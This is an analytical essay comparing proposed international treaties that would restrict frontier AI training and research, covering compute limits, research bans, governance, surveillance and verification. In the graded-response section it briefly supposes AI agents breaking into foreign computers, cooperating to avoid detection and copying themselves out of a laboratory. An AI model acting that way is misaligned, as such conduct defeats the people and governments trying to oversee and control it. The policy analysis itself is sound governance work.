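Miotti's answer is to review the limits at least once a year, at a conference in Geneva. This could work for large data centres, where inspectors can enforce whatever limit the conference sets. But the limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall at the same rate. If progress were threefold a year, a limit of 16 H100s would fall to 5.3 after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three. Governments would soon have to track single chips, and eventually monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and think it would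 be wrong even if it were. They want to restrict research so that the monitoring never becomes necessary.

The erosion might be slower, for two reasons. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the past gain in efficiency, including the transformer's, appears only in large training runs, and that small systems have improved far more slowly. If that continues, a limit that keeps runs small would also reduce the efficiency gains available for evading it. The historical rates also come from years when researchers had rapidly growing compute for experiments, and a treaty would take much of that compute away.

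These points weaken the case for a research ban in a short agreement, where governments could lower the limits once or twice and accept some error. They don't remove the case for a ban in the agreement that MIRI wants, which might last for decades. Even a twofold yearly gain would require governments to lower the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²² in less than seven years. Barnett thinks governments would need some research restrictions for any halt longer than a few months.

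The calculation also leaves out methods that need little compute from the start. Steady progress gives the parties time to notice that their limits are becoming too loose, but a new approach might not. Scher and colleagues point out that people learn from far less data than current AI systems need, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist. If someone found one that ran on ordinary computers, neither limit would restrict it.

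A system can also become more capable without further training if it computes for longer on each problem, and limits on training don't cover that computing. Barnett thinks governments might also have to monitor how people use AI, although dangerous amounts of such computing may be practical only in large data centres that inspectors already watch.

### Which research MIRI's draft restricts

Miotti defines "algorithmic improvement" in his draft but places no limit on research into it. Scher and colleagues restrict research in four areas:

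- better ways of training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase its capabilities or dramatically cut the compute it needs;
- ways of training that spread the work outside monitored sites or evade the FLOP limits;
- advances in making AI chips;
- the design of faster or more efficient AI chips.

A division of the treaty's technical body would classify each restricted activity as controlled or banned. Researchers could continue controlled work if their government monitored it and let the division review it. They would have to stop banned work, and nobody could fund, host, teach or publish it. The ban lists so many activities in order to cover projects that cross borders, such as one in which a company in one country has an employee in a second country who operates chips in a third.

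The draft contains no rule for deciding which restricted research is controlled and which is banned, and the division could later move research from one category to the other. A government that signed it wouldn't know how much research it was giving up.

MIRI's earlier version, on the If Anyone Builds It website, is clearer but much broader. It restricts any improvement in the capabilities or efficiency of frontier models, any training method suited to consumer hardware, and all AI research outside machine learning. Even making a chatbot slightly cheaper to run would be restricted research. Scher and colleagues excluded such small improvements by adding "significantly" and "dramatically", but somebody now has to decide how large an improvement is significant, ideally before a researcher makes it.

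The approved list of techniques avoids the problem for medium-sized training runs. Above 10²² FLOP, a developer only has to check whether a method is on the list, and a new method is forbidden until the technical body adds it. The burden of proof falls on the person who wants to proceed, as in the cloning convention that Annas, Andrews and Isasi proposed. Below 10²² FLOP the list doesn't apply, so the vaguer definition determines whether an experiment is legal.

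### Exemptions and borderline cases

Scher and colleagues would permit and encourage research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease, discovering drugs or modelling the climate, provided it doesn't advance AI's general abilities. The technical body could also authorise larger training runs for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses it considers safe. In the earlier version, two-thirds of the treaty's council had to vote for such an exemption. Miotti's proposal has no exemption for narrow systems, but it would create an international agency that could itself study highly powerful AI and learn how to control it.

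**Medical and biological models.** AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. It would need supervision under Miotti's draft but not under MIRI's. ESM3, a 2024 system that designs new proteins, took 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which exceeds the main limit in both drafts by 7 per cent. Its developers would need an exemption under MIRI's draft and couldn't get one under Miotti's. ESM3 couldn't take over the world, but a tool for designing proteins might help someone make a toxin, so an official deciding on the exemption would have to consider a danger that has little to do with superintelligence.

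Research with a narrow purpose can also produce general results. Google's researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 in a paper about machine translation, which sounds like the sort of application the draft encourages. The transformer became one of the most important advances in general-purpose AI. A research division might well have approved the project and recognized its mistake no earlier than anyone else. The draft also lists "scientific discovery" as an example of a permitted application, but a system that could make discoveries across the sciences would be close to what the treaty is supposed to prevent.

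**Safety research.** One purpose of a halt is to give researchers time to learn how to control AI, but their work often also makes AI more useful. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed training from human feedback partly to make AI systems do what people want. The method then helped turn language models into successful chatbots. Scher and colleagues list safety tests among the possible exemptions from the training limits, but they don't give safety research its own exemption from the research rules.

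Some safety research would still be possible. Without needing permission, a researcher could use 10²² FLOP to retrain an existing system, enough to train one with 70 billion weights on 24 billion more tokens. Studying how a system works without changing it would usually be legal too. But a new safety method would have to be on the approved list before anyone could try it at a larger scale, and researchers couldn't test it on systems much more capable than those that existed when the treaty began. If safety methods that work on today's systems fail on stronger ones, researchers might not learn how to end the halt safely. A treaty could reduce this problem by classifying safety research as controlled unless there was a specific reason to ban it.

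**Chip design.** The FLOP limits apply however fast the chips are. Scher and colleagues want to restrict chip research mainly because more efficient chips use less electricity, which would make a secret data centre harder to find. Yet they also want chips that can report how their owners use them, which would require new design work, and they cite an estimate that these would take two to five years to develop. A ban on better AI chips would probably hold back other electronics, because the same factories and manufacturing techniques produce chips for AI and for phones. This makes it hard to believe, as Scher and colleagues hope, that the research ban will do negligible damage outside AI.

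### Objections to forbidding research

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. People could keep using existing systems, so the main loss would be future improvements, including medical ones that might have saved lives. They believe that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction justifies this. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1 per cent and expects AI to cure major diseases within ten years could reasonably disagree. The losses also grow with time. Barnett expects opposition to increase as people come to depend on AI, which is one reason he wants a treaty to leave existing systems running.

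A second objection is that governments shouldn't decide what scientists may study or say. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that superintelligence can't be prevented in any other way. They cite American law on nuclear weapons, under which some information is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. Because later rulings held that source code is protected speech, an American ban on publishing or teaching AI methods would face a serious challenge in court. A ban on large training runs would be easier to defend, since it restricts the use of machinery rather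 than speech.

Vague rules make the loss of freedom worse, because careful scientists will avoid even legal work if they can't tell where the limits are. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could immediately change the boundaries of restricted research for thirty days if waiting would be dangerous, so a researcher might have to stop a project a week after legally starting it. It would help that the division would answer questions about borderline projects. A promise not to punish anyone for work that was legal when they did it would help too. The draft does require governments to provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries.

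Barnett warns that rules for human researchers would become far less effective if AI systems could do research, because existing systems could discover better methods without any large training run. Scher and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that AI systems didn't obviously seem capable of this yet, but that judgement is now more than a year old. A treaty signed today might have to restrict what people ask existing systems to do, which would be much more intrusive than limiting training.

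### How earlier research limits fared

Lawmakers dealing with human cloning mostly forbade a visible act, the creation of a cloned child, and disagreed about the research leading up to it. The Council of Europe's protocol of 1998, the first binding international ban, prohibits creating a human being who is genetically identical to another. Each country decides what counts as a "human being", so countries could join whether or not they allowed research on cloned embryos. The United Nations tried to settle the research question for all countries, but its members could not agree on a treaty.

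Britain's experience shows how a new technique can fall outside a legal definition. A British law of 1990 regulated live human embryos "where fertilisation is complete". Cloning involves no fertilisation, and in November 2001 a judge ruled that the law did not cover cloned embryos. Parliament banned the cloning of babies within about three weeks, and higher courts later reversed the judge's ruling. A treaty that defined AI as machine learning could fail in the same way, which is why MIRI's researchers want to be able to restrict other approaches. An international body with 100 or more members would probably take longer than three weeks to close such a gap.

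Nobody has credibly shown that a cloned child has been born. This is partly because of the bans, but also because cloning is technically difficult, few people want it, and a method discovered in 2006 for making versatile stem cells removed much of the need to clone embryos. Limits on editing embryos' genes, which is easier, proved weaker. In 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, despite Chinese guidelines against it. A court sent him to prison the following year. The wider effort to prevent such births survived this violation, but Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence could kill everyone.

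Biologists limited their own work in the 1970s, when they learned to combine DNA from different species. In July 1974, eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues everywhere to postpone two types of experiment, and as far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. One type would have given bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would have given them DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer.

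The full pause lasted only until February 1975, when about 140 people at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the estimated risk, and to keep a few experiments off limits. Scher and colleagues take this as evidence that scientists will accept prohibitions when they aren't sure they can contain a new danger. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the approach into rules with four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory to a sealed one. As evidence accumulated that the experiments were safer than people had feared, the agency relaxed the rules, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt.

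The rules affected what researchers did, but not always as intended. They required strict containment for natural human DNA, so a Harvard team trying to make human insulin went to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England in 1978, where its experiment failed. The company Genentech and its partners avoided those requirements by building the insulin gene from chemicals, and succeeded first. In California, a university team used a piece of bacterial DNA before the authorities had certified it, and later destroyed the results.

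These precedents are less encouraging for an AI treaty than the good record of compliance suggests. Berg's group asked a small profession to wait for months, when hardly anyone was making money from the technique. Biologists could also start with weakened bacteria in sealed rooms and learn whether their fears were justified. AI researchers can run small experiments too, but if the danger appears only in very capable systems, those experiments may not reveal it in advance.

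### Graded responses instead of a red line

Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, proposed in September 2026 that governments use graded levels of response instead of a fixed red line. The proposal is closer to the containment levels of 1976 than to a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP.

For example (the example isn't Liu's), a government might have to inform the other side when an AI agent breaks into a foreign computer. If several agents cooperated to avoid detection, both governments might inspect similar systems. If an agent copied itself out of a laboratory, they might suspend all training of such systems. The governments wouldn't have to agree in advance on the exact amount of compute at which AI becomes dangerous, and better methods wouldn't make the levels obsolete.

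Washington and Beijing already have to settle a question like this for the incident channel they agreed on in September. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo argues that both would need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thinks unauthorised access by an autonomous agent is a likely trigger. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution adds that anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons should quickly reach both countries' leaders. Their suggestions describe two levels of a graded system.

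Responding to what AI systems do has a weakness, because the systems already exist by then. Barnett points out that an ordinary training run leaves many copies of the weights on different chips, and that nobody knows how to prove to another government that every copy is gone. He also doubts that there will be a clear signal before it is too late to act. Graded responses therefore suit dangers that grow slowly and cause minor incidents along the way. To deal with a sudden jump in capability, they would need to be backed by a limit on training, and a treaty could include both. MIRI's draft partly combines the two, since the technical body could pause a permitted training run if the system began to show worrying abilities.

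Graded responses look politically easier to agree on than a halt. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that on 20 November Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "some joint guardrails", while the Chinese record of their meeting added little detail. A few days earlier, an article in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, had warned that AI might develop its own goals and threaten human survival, but it didn't call for slowing down. Neither government has proposed a limit on training.

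## Who would decide, and what would make the decisions legitimate

A treaty that restricts research needs somebody to decide what is dangerous, change the limits as methods improve and settle disputes. Each decision will hurt some governments and companies. They are more likely to obey a decision they consider legitimate, meaning they accept that the decision-makers had the right to make it even if they dislike the result. Legitimacy depends largely on who consented to the arrangement, who has a say in it, who can appeal and who bears the burdens.

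The main proposals differ widely on who would decide. Wilson would give the power to decide to a body of experts, whom a majority of states could overrule. Scher and colleagues would give it to the United States and China. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organisation that would examine how each country regulates AI and certify those that meet international standards.

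### One decision in Wilson's treaty

Suppose a company finds a way to train AI systems with a tenth of the usual compute, and researchers disagree about whether this is dangerous. (The example is invented. Wilson's own is a swarm of tiny robots that search for oil underground.)

Wilson's experts would judge whether the available data gave "reasonable grounds for concern" that a method's risk was above an acceptable level, a test that comes from a European Commission paper of 2000. They would not need proof of danger. If they found such grounds, every party to the treaty would have to regulate the method, or prohibit it until researchers understood it better.

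Once the experts had found a reason for concern, the burden of proof would fall on the company, which could continue only if it rebutted the finding. This is milder than the cloning convention of Annas, Andrews and Isasi, which outlawed the activity from the start. Wilson doesn't say how strong the rebuttal has to be. Complete proof is impossible, since no test can show that a method will never contribute to a dangerous system.

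A majority of all parties, or perhaps two-thirds, could vote to overrule the experts if they thought a decision went too far. In a treaty with 190 parties, that would take 96 or 127 votes. Abstaining or staying away would have the same effect as voting for the experts, so most decisions would probably stand.

A dispute could also go to court. Each state might set up a "science court", or the treaty might create an international court open to citizens, like the European Court of Human Rights. Wilson wants the judges to be lawyers who understand science, because he thinks ordinary courts handle such cases badly. American judges, for example, must consider whether expert evidence is testable and whether other scientists generally accept it. Nobody can test a prediction of human extinction, and most scientists will not accept one they find very improbable. His science courts would therefore have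 to consider minority scientific opinions, even untestable ones.

Such a rule would have helped the people who sued over the Large Hadron Collider, but it would also help anyone with a far-fetched theory. Wilson doesn't explain how a judge should recognise an unfounded warning. Courts can also be too slow, as the European Court of Human Rights often takes years to decide a case. Wilson's international court could issue injunctions in the meantime, but that would also make it easier to stop harmless research.

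### A duty to act

Wilson's procedure relies on one form of the precautionary principle. Treaties apply the principle in several ways, which differ in what they would require of a government that was unsure about the company's new method.

Under a negative version of the precautionary principle, like the one in the 1992 climate convention, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason for postponing action. They could still do nothing for other reasons, such as the expense of regulation. The climate version is also non-binding, since it covers only what governments "should" do.

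World Trade Organization rules on food safety and on animal and plant health normally require a scientific justification for restricting imports, but a member may restrict them as a precaution when there is too little evidence to assess a risk. A similar exception for AI would let a government keep out products made with a new method, but a neighbouring country could go on using the method.

An affirmative version would oblige the government to act. Wilson's example is CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, whose parties "shall" act in the best interest of a species when they are uncertain about it. They also have to remove protection in stages. A species in the most protected category has to spend time under observation in the next one before they can take it off the lists. (The wording about uncertainty comes from a resolution that the parties adopted in 1994, not from the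 convention itself, so it is a weaker precedent than Wilson suggests.)

Wilson chooses an affirmative, binding duty because a catastrophe that began in one country would affect every country. Exceptions would produce different levels of protection in different places, and states would be less likely to follow a rule that didn't bind them. He would use the other versions for narrower purposes. A negative clause could remove an excuse for breaking the treaty's other rules, and an exception could prevent trade law from interfering with the treaty.

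A duty to act doesn't answer Sunstein's objection, because it doesn't settle which action to take. Wilson leaves that judgement to the experts.

Wilson gives them two further options for when no amount of research could establish the probability of disaster. They could identify an "extremely bad worst case scenario" and require precautions against it, however unlikely it was, as long as the precautions were cheap and didn't take money from other crucial investments. For example, they might require a failsafe in any superintelligent AI that controls weapons. Alternatively, they could ban a technology until scientists showed that its worst effects would fall short of a global catastrophe. Only the second option could justify a halt to frontier AI, because a halt would cost far too much to qualify as a cheap precaution. Wilson sets no limit on what such a ban may cost.

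### Experts, the public and the scientists themselves

Wilson models the expert body on the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The body could require permits, set safety rules for laboratories, ban technologies and punish violators even if they had caused no harm. But the EPA works under laws that an elected Congress can change, and no world legislature exists to do the same for an international body. Wilson tries to make up for this by building representation into the body itself.

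Its members would be scientists, lawyers, government officials and representatives of civil society (campaign groups and other organisations outside government). Wilson wants them chosen for their expertise and from all parts of the world. The scientists could estimate how likely a disaster is, but they have no special authority on how much risk is acceptable, so he wants the civil society members to advise them on how much the public would tolerate. A separate office would hold public events around the world and report the opinions it collected, which the experts would have to consider. They would also have to invite public comments before any major decision that wasn't urgent.

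Organisations could attend the parties' conferences too. Under CITES, a qualified organisation may take part as a non-voting observer unless a third of the parties object. A single government therefore can't exclude a foreign critic, although a national organisation needs its own government's approval. Observers make secret deals harder, but the organisations that can afford to attend every conference are not a fair sample of the public. They would probably include AI companies and their trade associations.

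Wilson doesn't trust scientists to assess the risks of their own work, because they also want to profit, make discoveries and beat their rivals. The physicists at CERN, for example, judged for themselves whether their collider was safe. Wilson would require researchers to take training in catastrophic risks and to join professional bodies modelled on American bar associations. These bodies would punish unethical conduct, and members would have to report colleagues and superiors who broke the rules. The duties would cover private research as well as government projects, which is essential in AI because companies do most of the frontier work. Expulsion would be a weaker penalty than it is for lawyers, who can't practise without a licence, because an expelled programmer could still work on AI at home.

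Wilson would require laboratories doing sufficiently dangerous research to register internationally, announce certain experiments in advance and open their records to inspectors. His model is a 2002 American law that required food companies to register. He would also limit the number of laboratories to what regulators could supervise, and make governments pay for any significant damage from a laboratory they had failed to regulate properly. In AI, a cap on laboratories would also protect established companies from new competitors, so they might lobby for a lower cap than safety required.

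Another office would decide when scientists had to remove dangerous details from a paper. Wilson was thinking of the H5N1 bird flu experiments. In December 2011, an American advisory board recommended that journals leave out the methods, but it could not require this. In March 2012, after the researchers had revised their papers and presented more evidence, the board changed its mind, although a third of its members still opposed publishing one of the papers in full. The journals then published both. If the first recommendation had been binding, the researchers would have needed a quick way to appeal. An office that was too lenient would be worse in one respect than one that was too strict, because nobody can take back a published method.

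### Binding states that voted no

Under Wilson's proposal, experts could regulate a technology the treaty already covered, but only states could change the treaty. The experts would draft a resolution, and a simple or two-thirds majority of the parties would make it binding on all. A state normally takes on a new obligation only by its own consent, so agreeing to be bound by a majority vote would be a major concession. Wilson's model is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits substances that damage the ozone layer.

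Articles 2 and 6 of the protocol set out how the parties can tighten the limits:

1. At least every four years, the parties assess the limits in the light of the latest science.
2. The protocol's secretariat sends out any proposed reduction at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
3. At the meeting, the parties make every effort to reach consensus.
4. If they fail, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting can adopt the reduction. The majority must include most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting.
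5. The new limit binds every party six months after official notice of the decision, unless the parties choose another date. No national parliament has to ratify it.

The original text required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption, which protected the countries that used these chemicals most. In 1990 the parties agreed to require separate majorities among developing countries and among other countries instead.

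The procedure has worked well. In 1987 the parties planned to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 they decided to end it by 2000, and in 1992 the industrialised countries brought the date forward to 1996. The parties have always reached consensus without a vote, but the possibility of losing one gives a reluctant government a reason to compromise.

The protocol's two-thirds vote applies only to substances that the parties already control. Adding a new substance requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Wilson would go further and let a vote bring an entirely new technology under the treaty, so a government that had accepted limits on AI might be bound by limits on a field it had never considered. It would be safer to let a vote lower an existing FLOP limit but require fresh ratification for anything outside the treaty's original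 subject.

CITES gives its parties more freedom to refuse a decision. They can add a species to the protected lists by a two-thirds vote, but any party that enters a reservation within 90 days is exempt from that listing. A similar exemption would ruin an AI treaty if the country with the leading laboratories used it.

Even the Montreal Protocol's procedure may be too slow for AI, because it normally takes at least a year to turn a proposal into a binding limit. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, then by the time a reduction took effect, a model trained within the old limit could match one that would have needed three times as much compute when the reduction was proposed.

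### A council of two

Scher and colleagues want far fewer states to decide. Their Executive Council would begin with the United States and China as its only members. It would set the agreement's policy and budget and appoint the Director-General, who runs the technical body. Both members would have to agree to anything new, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. They could invite other governments to join a discussion and see confidential information, but not to vote.

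The other parties would have little control over the treaty they had joined. An amendment would take effect as soon as the Council agreed on it. The Council would have to send the text to the other parties and explain it, but they would have no vote. They could recommend amendments, which the Council could ignore, and attend a review conference every three years. Scher and his co-authors write in their commentary that major revisions need substantial support from the parties, but their text requires the support of only two.

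Disputes would go to the same Council. A government accused of breaking the agreement would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If that didn't resolve the matter, the Council could impose more monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action. But the article on disputes doesn't require a member to abstain from its own case, so the Council's two members, the United States and China, could presumably each block a finding against themselves, while no other country could. Requiring the accused to abstain would leave its main rival as the only judge, which neither power is likely to accept. The Council would therefore need an outside arbitrator to judge its own members fairly.

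MIRI's earlier draft, on the If Anyone Builds It website, resembles the United Nations much more closely. Every party would have one vote in a conference that set policy and the budget. A council of 15 would approve changes to the training limits. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto, and the conference would elect the other ten members. The council could meet with ten members present and, if it failed to reach consensus within 24 hours, decide by a majority of those voting. Six states could therefore change the limits for the whole world even if the United States and China were absent or voted against the change.

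### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues would leave national governments to supervise companies. Their International AI Organization would set minimum standards, then check whether each country had adopted them in law and could enforce them. For example, an American regulator would license OpenAI, and the organization would assess that regulator. Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries.

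Aviation already works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards and audits how governments apply them, but it doesn't license airlines or pilots. If a country doesn't meet the standards, the United States can ban its airlines from American airports.

The proposal is much less restrictive than MIRI's. Trager and his co-authors suggest requiring a licence for training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft would forbid them. They also exclude AI that a government builds for its armed forces or intelligence services, because they expect military agreements to take longer. A country could therefore keep its certificate while its military developed the systems other countries feared most.

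National supervision is meant to protect trade secrets, since foreign inspectors would not need to enter the leading laboratories. But the people who write the standards may need to know how the best systems work. Trager and colleagues suggest that the organisation could sometimes consider a standard that a state recommends without explaining the technical reasons. The other members would then have to trust a government whose companies might benefit from the rule.

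For the board, they discuss giving powerful states more influence through permanent seats, votes weighted by the size of their economies, or consensus, which tends to favour the powerful in practice. They are attracted to the International Atomic Energy Agency's practice of reserving board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology at the time. Under a similar rule for AI, seats would move as the technology spread, whereas the Security Council still has the permanent members chosen in 1945. However, the rule would reward a country for having a more advanced AI industry, an awkward incentive in an organisation meant to reduce the danger of competition.

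Trager and colleagues would reserve other seats for countries without frontier laboratories, technical experts and civil society. They warn that industry may capture bodies that set standards. One remedy they describe is that of the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and gives environmental, social and economic interests equal voting power. (Two of the twelve authors worked for Microsoft, which such an organisation's standards would affect.)

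### Consent, representation, appeal and cost

| | Wilson | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues | Trager and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who consents | States join, and a majority can later bind them all | States join, and a council majority can later change the limits | States join, and two of them can later change the terms | Governments adopt the standards in their own laws |
| Who has a say | Experts, all parties and observers | All parties, with 15 on the council | The United States and China, and others by invitation | A board of states, experts and civil society |
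| Who can appeal | Citizens, to a court | Governments, to the council, if approval takes too long | Governments, to the Council | No procedure in the outline of the organisation's governance |
| Who pays | Governments, if poor regulation leads to damage | All parties, on a scale based on the UN's | Council members | Each country for its own regulator, with help for poorer ones |

A country's consent to a treaty means less if refusing to join would harm it. MIRI's drafts deny non-parties the right to own large clusters of AI chips, and under Trager's plan an uncertified country could lose access to major markets. A small country might sign because it had no real alternative. Scher and colleagues would authorise members to use force, as a last resort, against a state that had never joined but was trying to build superintelligence. They justify this as self-defence, an argument that depends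 on other governments accepting that a single superintelligence, built anywhere, would threaten everyone.

Who is represented in a treaty depends first on who drafts it. In *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*, Wilson and Baum (2013) compared the organisations that might do the drafting. In the UN's Economic and Social Council, for example, more than 3,500 non-governmental organisations could take part in consultations, but only a member state could propose treaty text. Wilson and Baum preferred a new body, possibly modelled on the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which drafted the wildlife trade treaty CITES and has both governments and private organisations as members. Such a body would let outsiders influence the text before governments had settled their positions, but states would still have to adopt the treaty.

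Taiwan would be especially hard to represent. It makes most of the world's AI chips, so almost any compute treaty would depend on its factories, but it isn't a member of the UN and China claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without being a recognised party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China would then help write the rules for Taiwan's most important industry, and Taiwan would have to follow them without having had a vote.

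Only Wilson's design lets private citizens challenge a decision themselves. In the others, a researcher whose project was wrongly stopped would have to persuade a government to complain, possibly the same government that had stopped it. The technical body in Scher's draft could also extend the ban to a new kind of research almost immediately. A small independent tribunal that could hear urgent cases within days would provide much of the missing recourse without changing who sets the limits.

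The organisation's budget is probably the smallest of the costs. Under Scher's draft, the two Council members, the United States and China, would pay it, which would spare poor countries but make the technical body dependent on those two governments. On the UN's current scale of contributions, the United States pays 22 per cent and China about 20 per cent, so under the earlier draft they might pay around two-fifths of the budget while holding two of the council's 15 votes.

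Countries would lose far more in missed opportunities. Those without frontier laboratories would give up less industry than the United States, but they would also lose the chance to catch up. According to *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, India has argued that AI governance must not freeze the gap in capabilities. Administering a treaty also takes resources, and Wilson and Baum warned that some developing countries lacked enough to run more of them. Under Trager and colleagues' proposal, such countries could ask the organisation to monitor their companies for them. There is a precedent in aviation, where experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went to Kyrgyzstan after a 2016 audit to help correct a safety problem.

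### Would two powers rule the rest?

The Tribune raises this objection to the talks on superintelligence that Trump and Xi agreed to begin in September. It argues that a two-country dialogue about stability could turn into an attempt to write rules for everyone, while other political leaders are calling for the UN to consider a common body. Scher's Council would openly give the two powers the role of writing those rules.

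Scher and colleagues reply that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer parties have to approve each change, and that no agreement can work without the United States and China. The argument about speed is weaker than it looks. If each member of a council independently supports a proposed change with the same probability, the chance that the council adopts it is as follows.

| Chance that each member agrees | Two members, both must agree | 15 members, all must agree | 15 members, majority decides |
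|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 21% | Over 99.9% |
| 60% | 36% | 0.05% | 79% |

A council of two is much more likely to act than a council of 15 in which everyone has a veto, but less likely than a council of 15 that decides by majority. The calculation is crude, because real governments influence one another and larger bodies take longer to debate. Still, it suggests that vetoes hinder action more than the number of members does.

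Deadlock between the two powers would also loosen the limits in practice, because the FLOP limits would stay the same while better methods allowed developers to do more within them. The Director-General could lower a limit in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both members approved it. Scher and colleagues defend the consensus rule as protection against pressure to relax the limits, and it would prevent one power from relaxing them alone. It would not stop better methods from weakening the limits, but the agreement could counter this by lowering them automatically each year unless the Council agreed otherwise.

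The argument about power is stronger. The United States and China have most of the leading laboratories, and a limit that six small states imposed on them would probably achieve nothing. This justifies giving both countries a veto, but not denying everyone else a vote. As in the Montreal Protocol, a decision could need two kinds of majority, for example the agreement of both powers and of most other parties. The Director-General's temporary powers would still allow a quick response to an emergency.

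Other countries have good reason to want that second majority. Under Scher's draft, the United States and China could agree to amend the limits to exempt their own projects, and no other party could stop them. The Tribune predicts that their rivalry will restrain such collusion and give countries like India some leverage. That may be true while the rivalry lasts, but the rivalry is a poor safeguard for an agreement meant to last decades.

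### Surveillance and the abuse of power

A government that enforced these rules would know where the country's powerful chips were, what people used them for and which researchers had the skills to build dangerous systems. It could use that knowledge against opponents, or label inconvenient research as dangerous. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse parts of their system for authoritarian purposes, including its concentration of AI hardware and its monitoring of training and researchers.

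They answer that the alternative is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight and perhaps no way to remove them. An agreement that prevented this would give societies time to develop better institutions. They add that governments already carry out surveillance, inspect nuclear sites and restrict some publications. They also argue that narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries could limit abuse.

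The comparison persuades only people who think somebody could soon build a superintelligence and keep control of it. Scher and his co-authors doubt that anyone could control one with present methods, and an uncontrolled system wouldn't make its owner a dictator. They therefore accept the risk of abuse mainly because of the danger of extinction. Someone who considers superintelligence distant or impossible would see no greater danger to justify the surveillance.

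Existing surveillance also offers doubtful reassurance, because a narrow legal power can become a very broad one without the public knowing. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress let investigators demand business records relevant to terrorism. The National Security Agency secretly used this power to collect records of most Americans' telephone calls. The public found out only because Edward Snowden, a contractor, broke secrecy rules to reveal the programme in 2013. Two years later a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised it.

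The system's legitimacy would also depend on how many people it watched. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to restricted research, and clusters of more than 16 H100s are rare outside companies and universities. Watching so few people would be more like supervising nuclear scientists than monitoring a whole population. But more people would have to be watched if better methods made smaller computers dangerous, so the agreement should require new approval from national parliaments before inspectors could monitor ordinary people's machines.

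Joint control by the United States and China alone would protect people less than it sounds. The Council could stop one government from cheating on the other, but neither would have much reason to object when the other mistreated its own citizens. An American veto over training limits would not help a Chinese researcher whom the police accused of banned work. Wilson's international court might, but only if China accepted its authority, which it has little reason to do.

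## How compliance with research limits could be checked

Governments that signed a treaty restricting AI research would want to verify that the others were complying. Large training runs are conspicuous, but an experiment that leads to a better training method may need no more hardware than the treaty allows anyone to own.

### Experiments below the limit

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in the initial training of Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. He estimated from the original papers how much computing each took to develop. A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. MIRI's draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so researchers could have developed at least half of them without being monitored.

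Google's researchers trained all the models in the original transformer paper on a single machine with eight chips much older than the H100, using about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A cluster of 16 H100s running at half its peak speed could do the same amount of computation in about 42 minutes.

Some innovations need many chips but very few operations (FLOP). Testing ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's training among many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s but a negligible number of operations. A quarter of the innovations on Barnett's list used a negligible number of operations, so a limit on FLOP alone would miss them.

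The estimates could be wrong in either direction. Papers seldom describe failed experiments, so the developers must have used more computing than Barnett counted. But they had plenty of it, and researchers with only a few chips would use less. The amount of hardware used to develop a typical innovation has roughly doubled every year. If that continued, the median innovation in 2028 would take about 1,000 H100s. A cap would then restrict research much more, unless researchers have been using more chips only because they had them. Barnett concludes that caps on computing are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically by themselves.

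### Scale, skills and automation

Aaron Scher, who also co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) that many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one. This gives inspectors an advantage, because a secret project would have to either use more chips, which would make it easier to find, or risk a large training run on methods it had never tested at scale.

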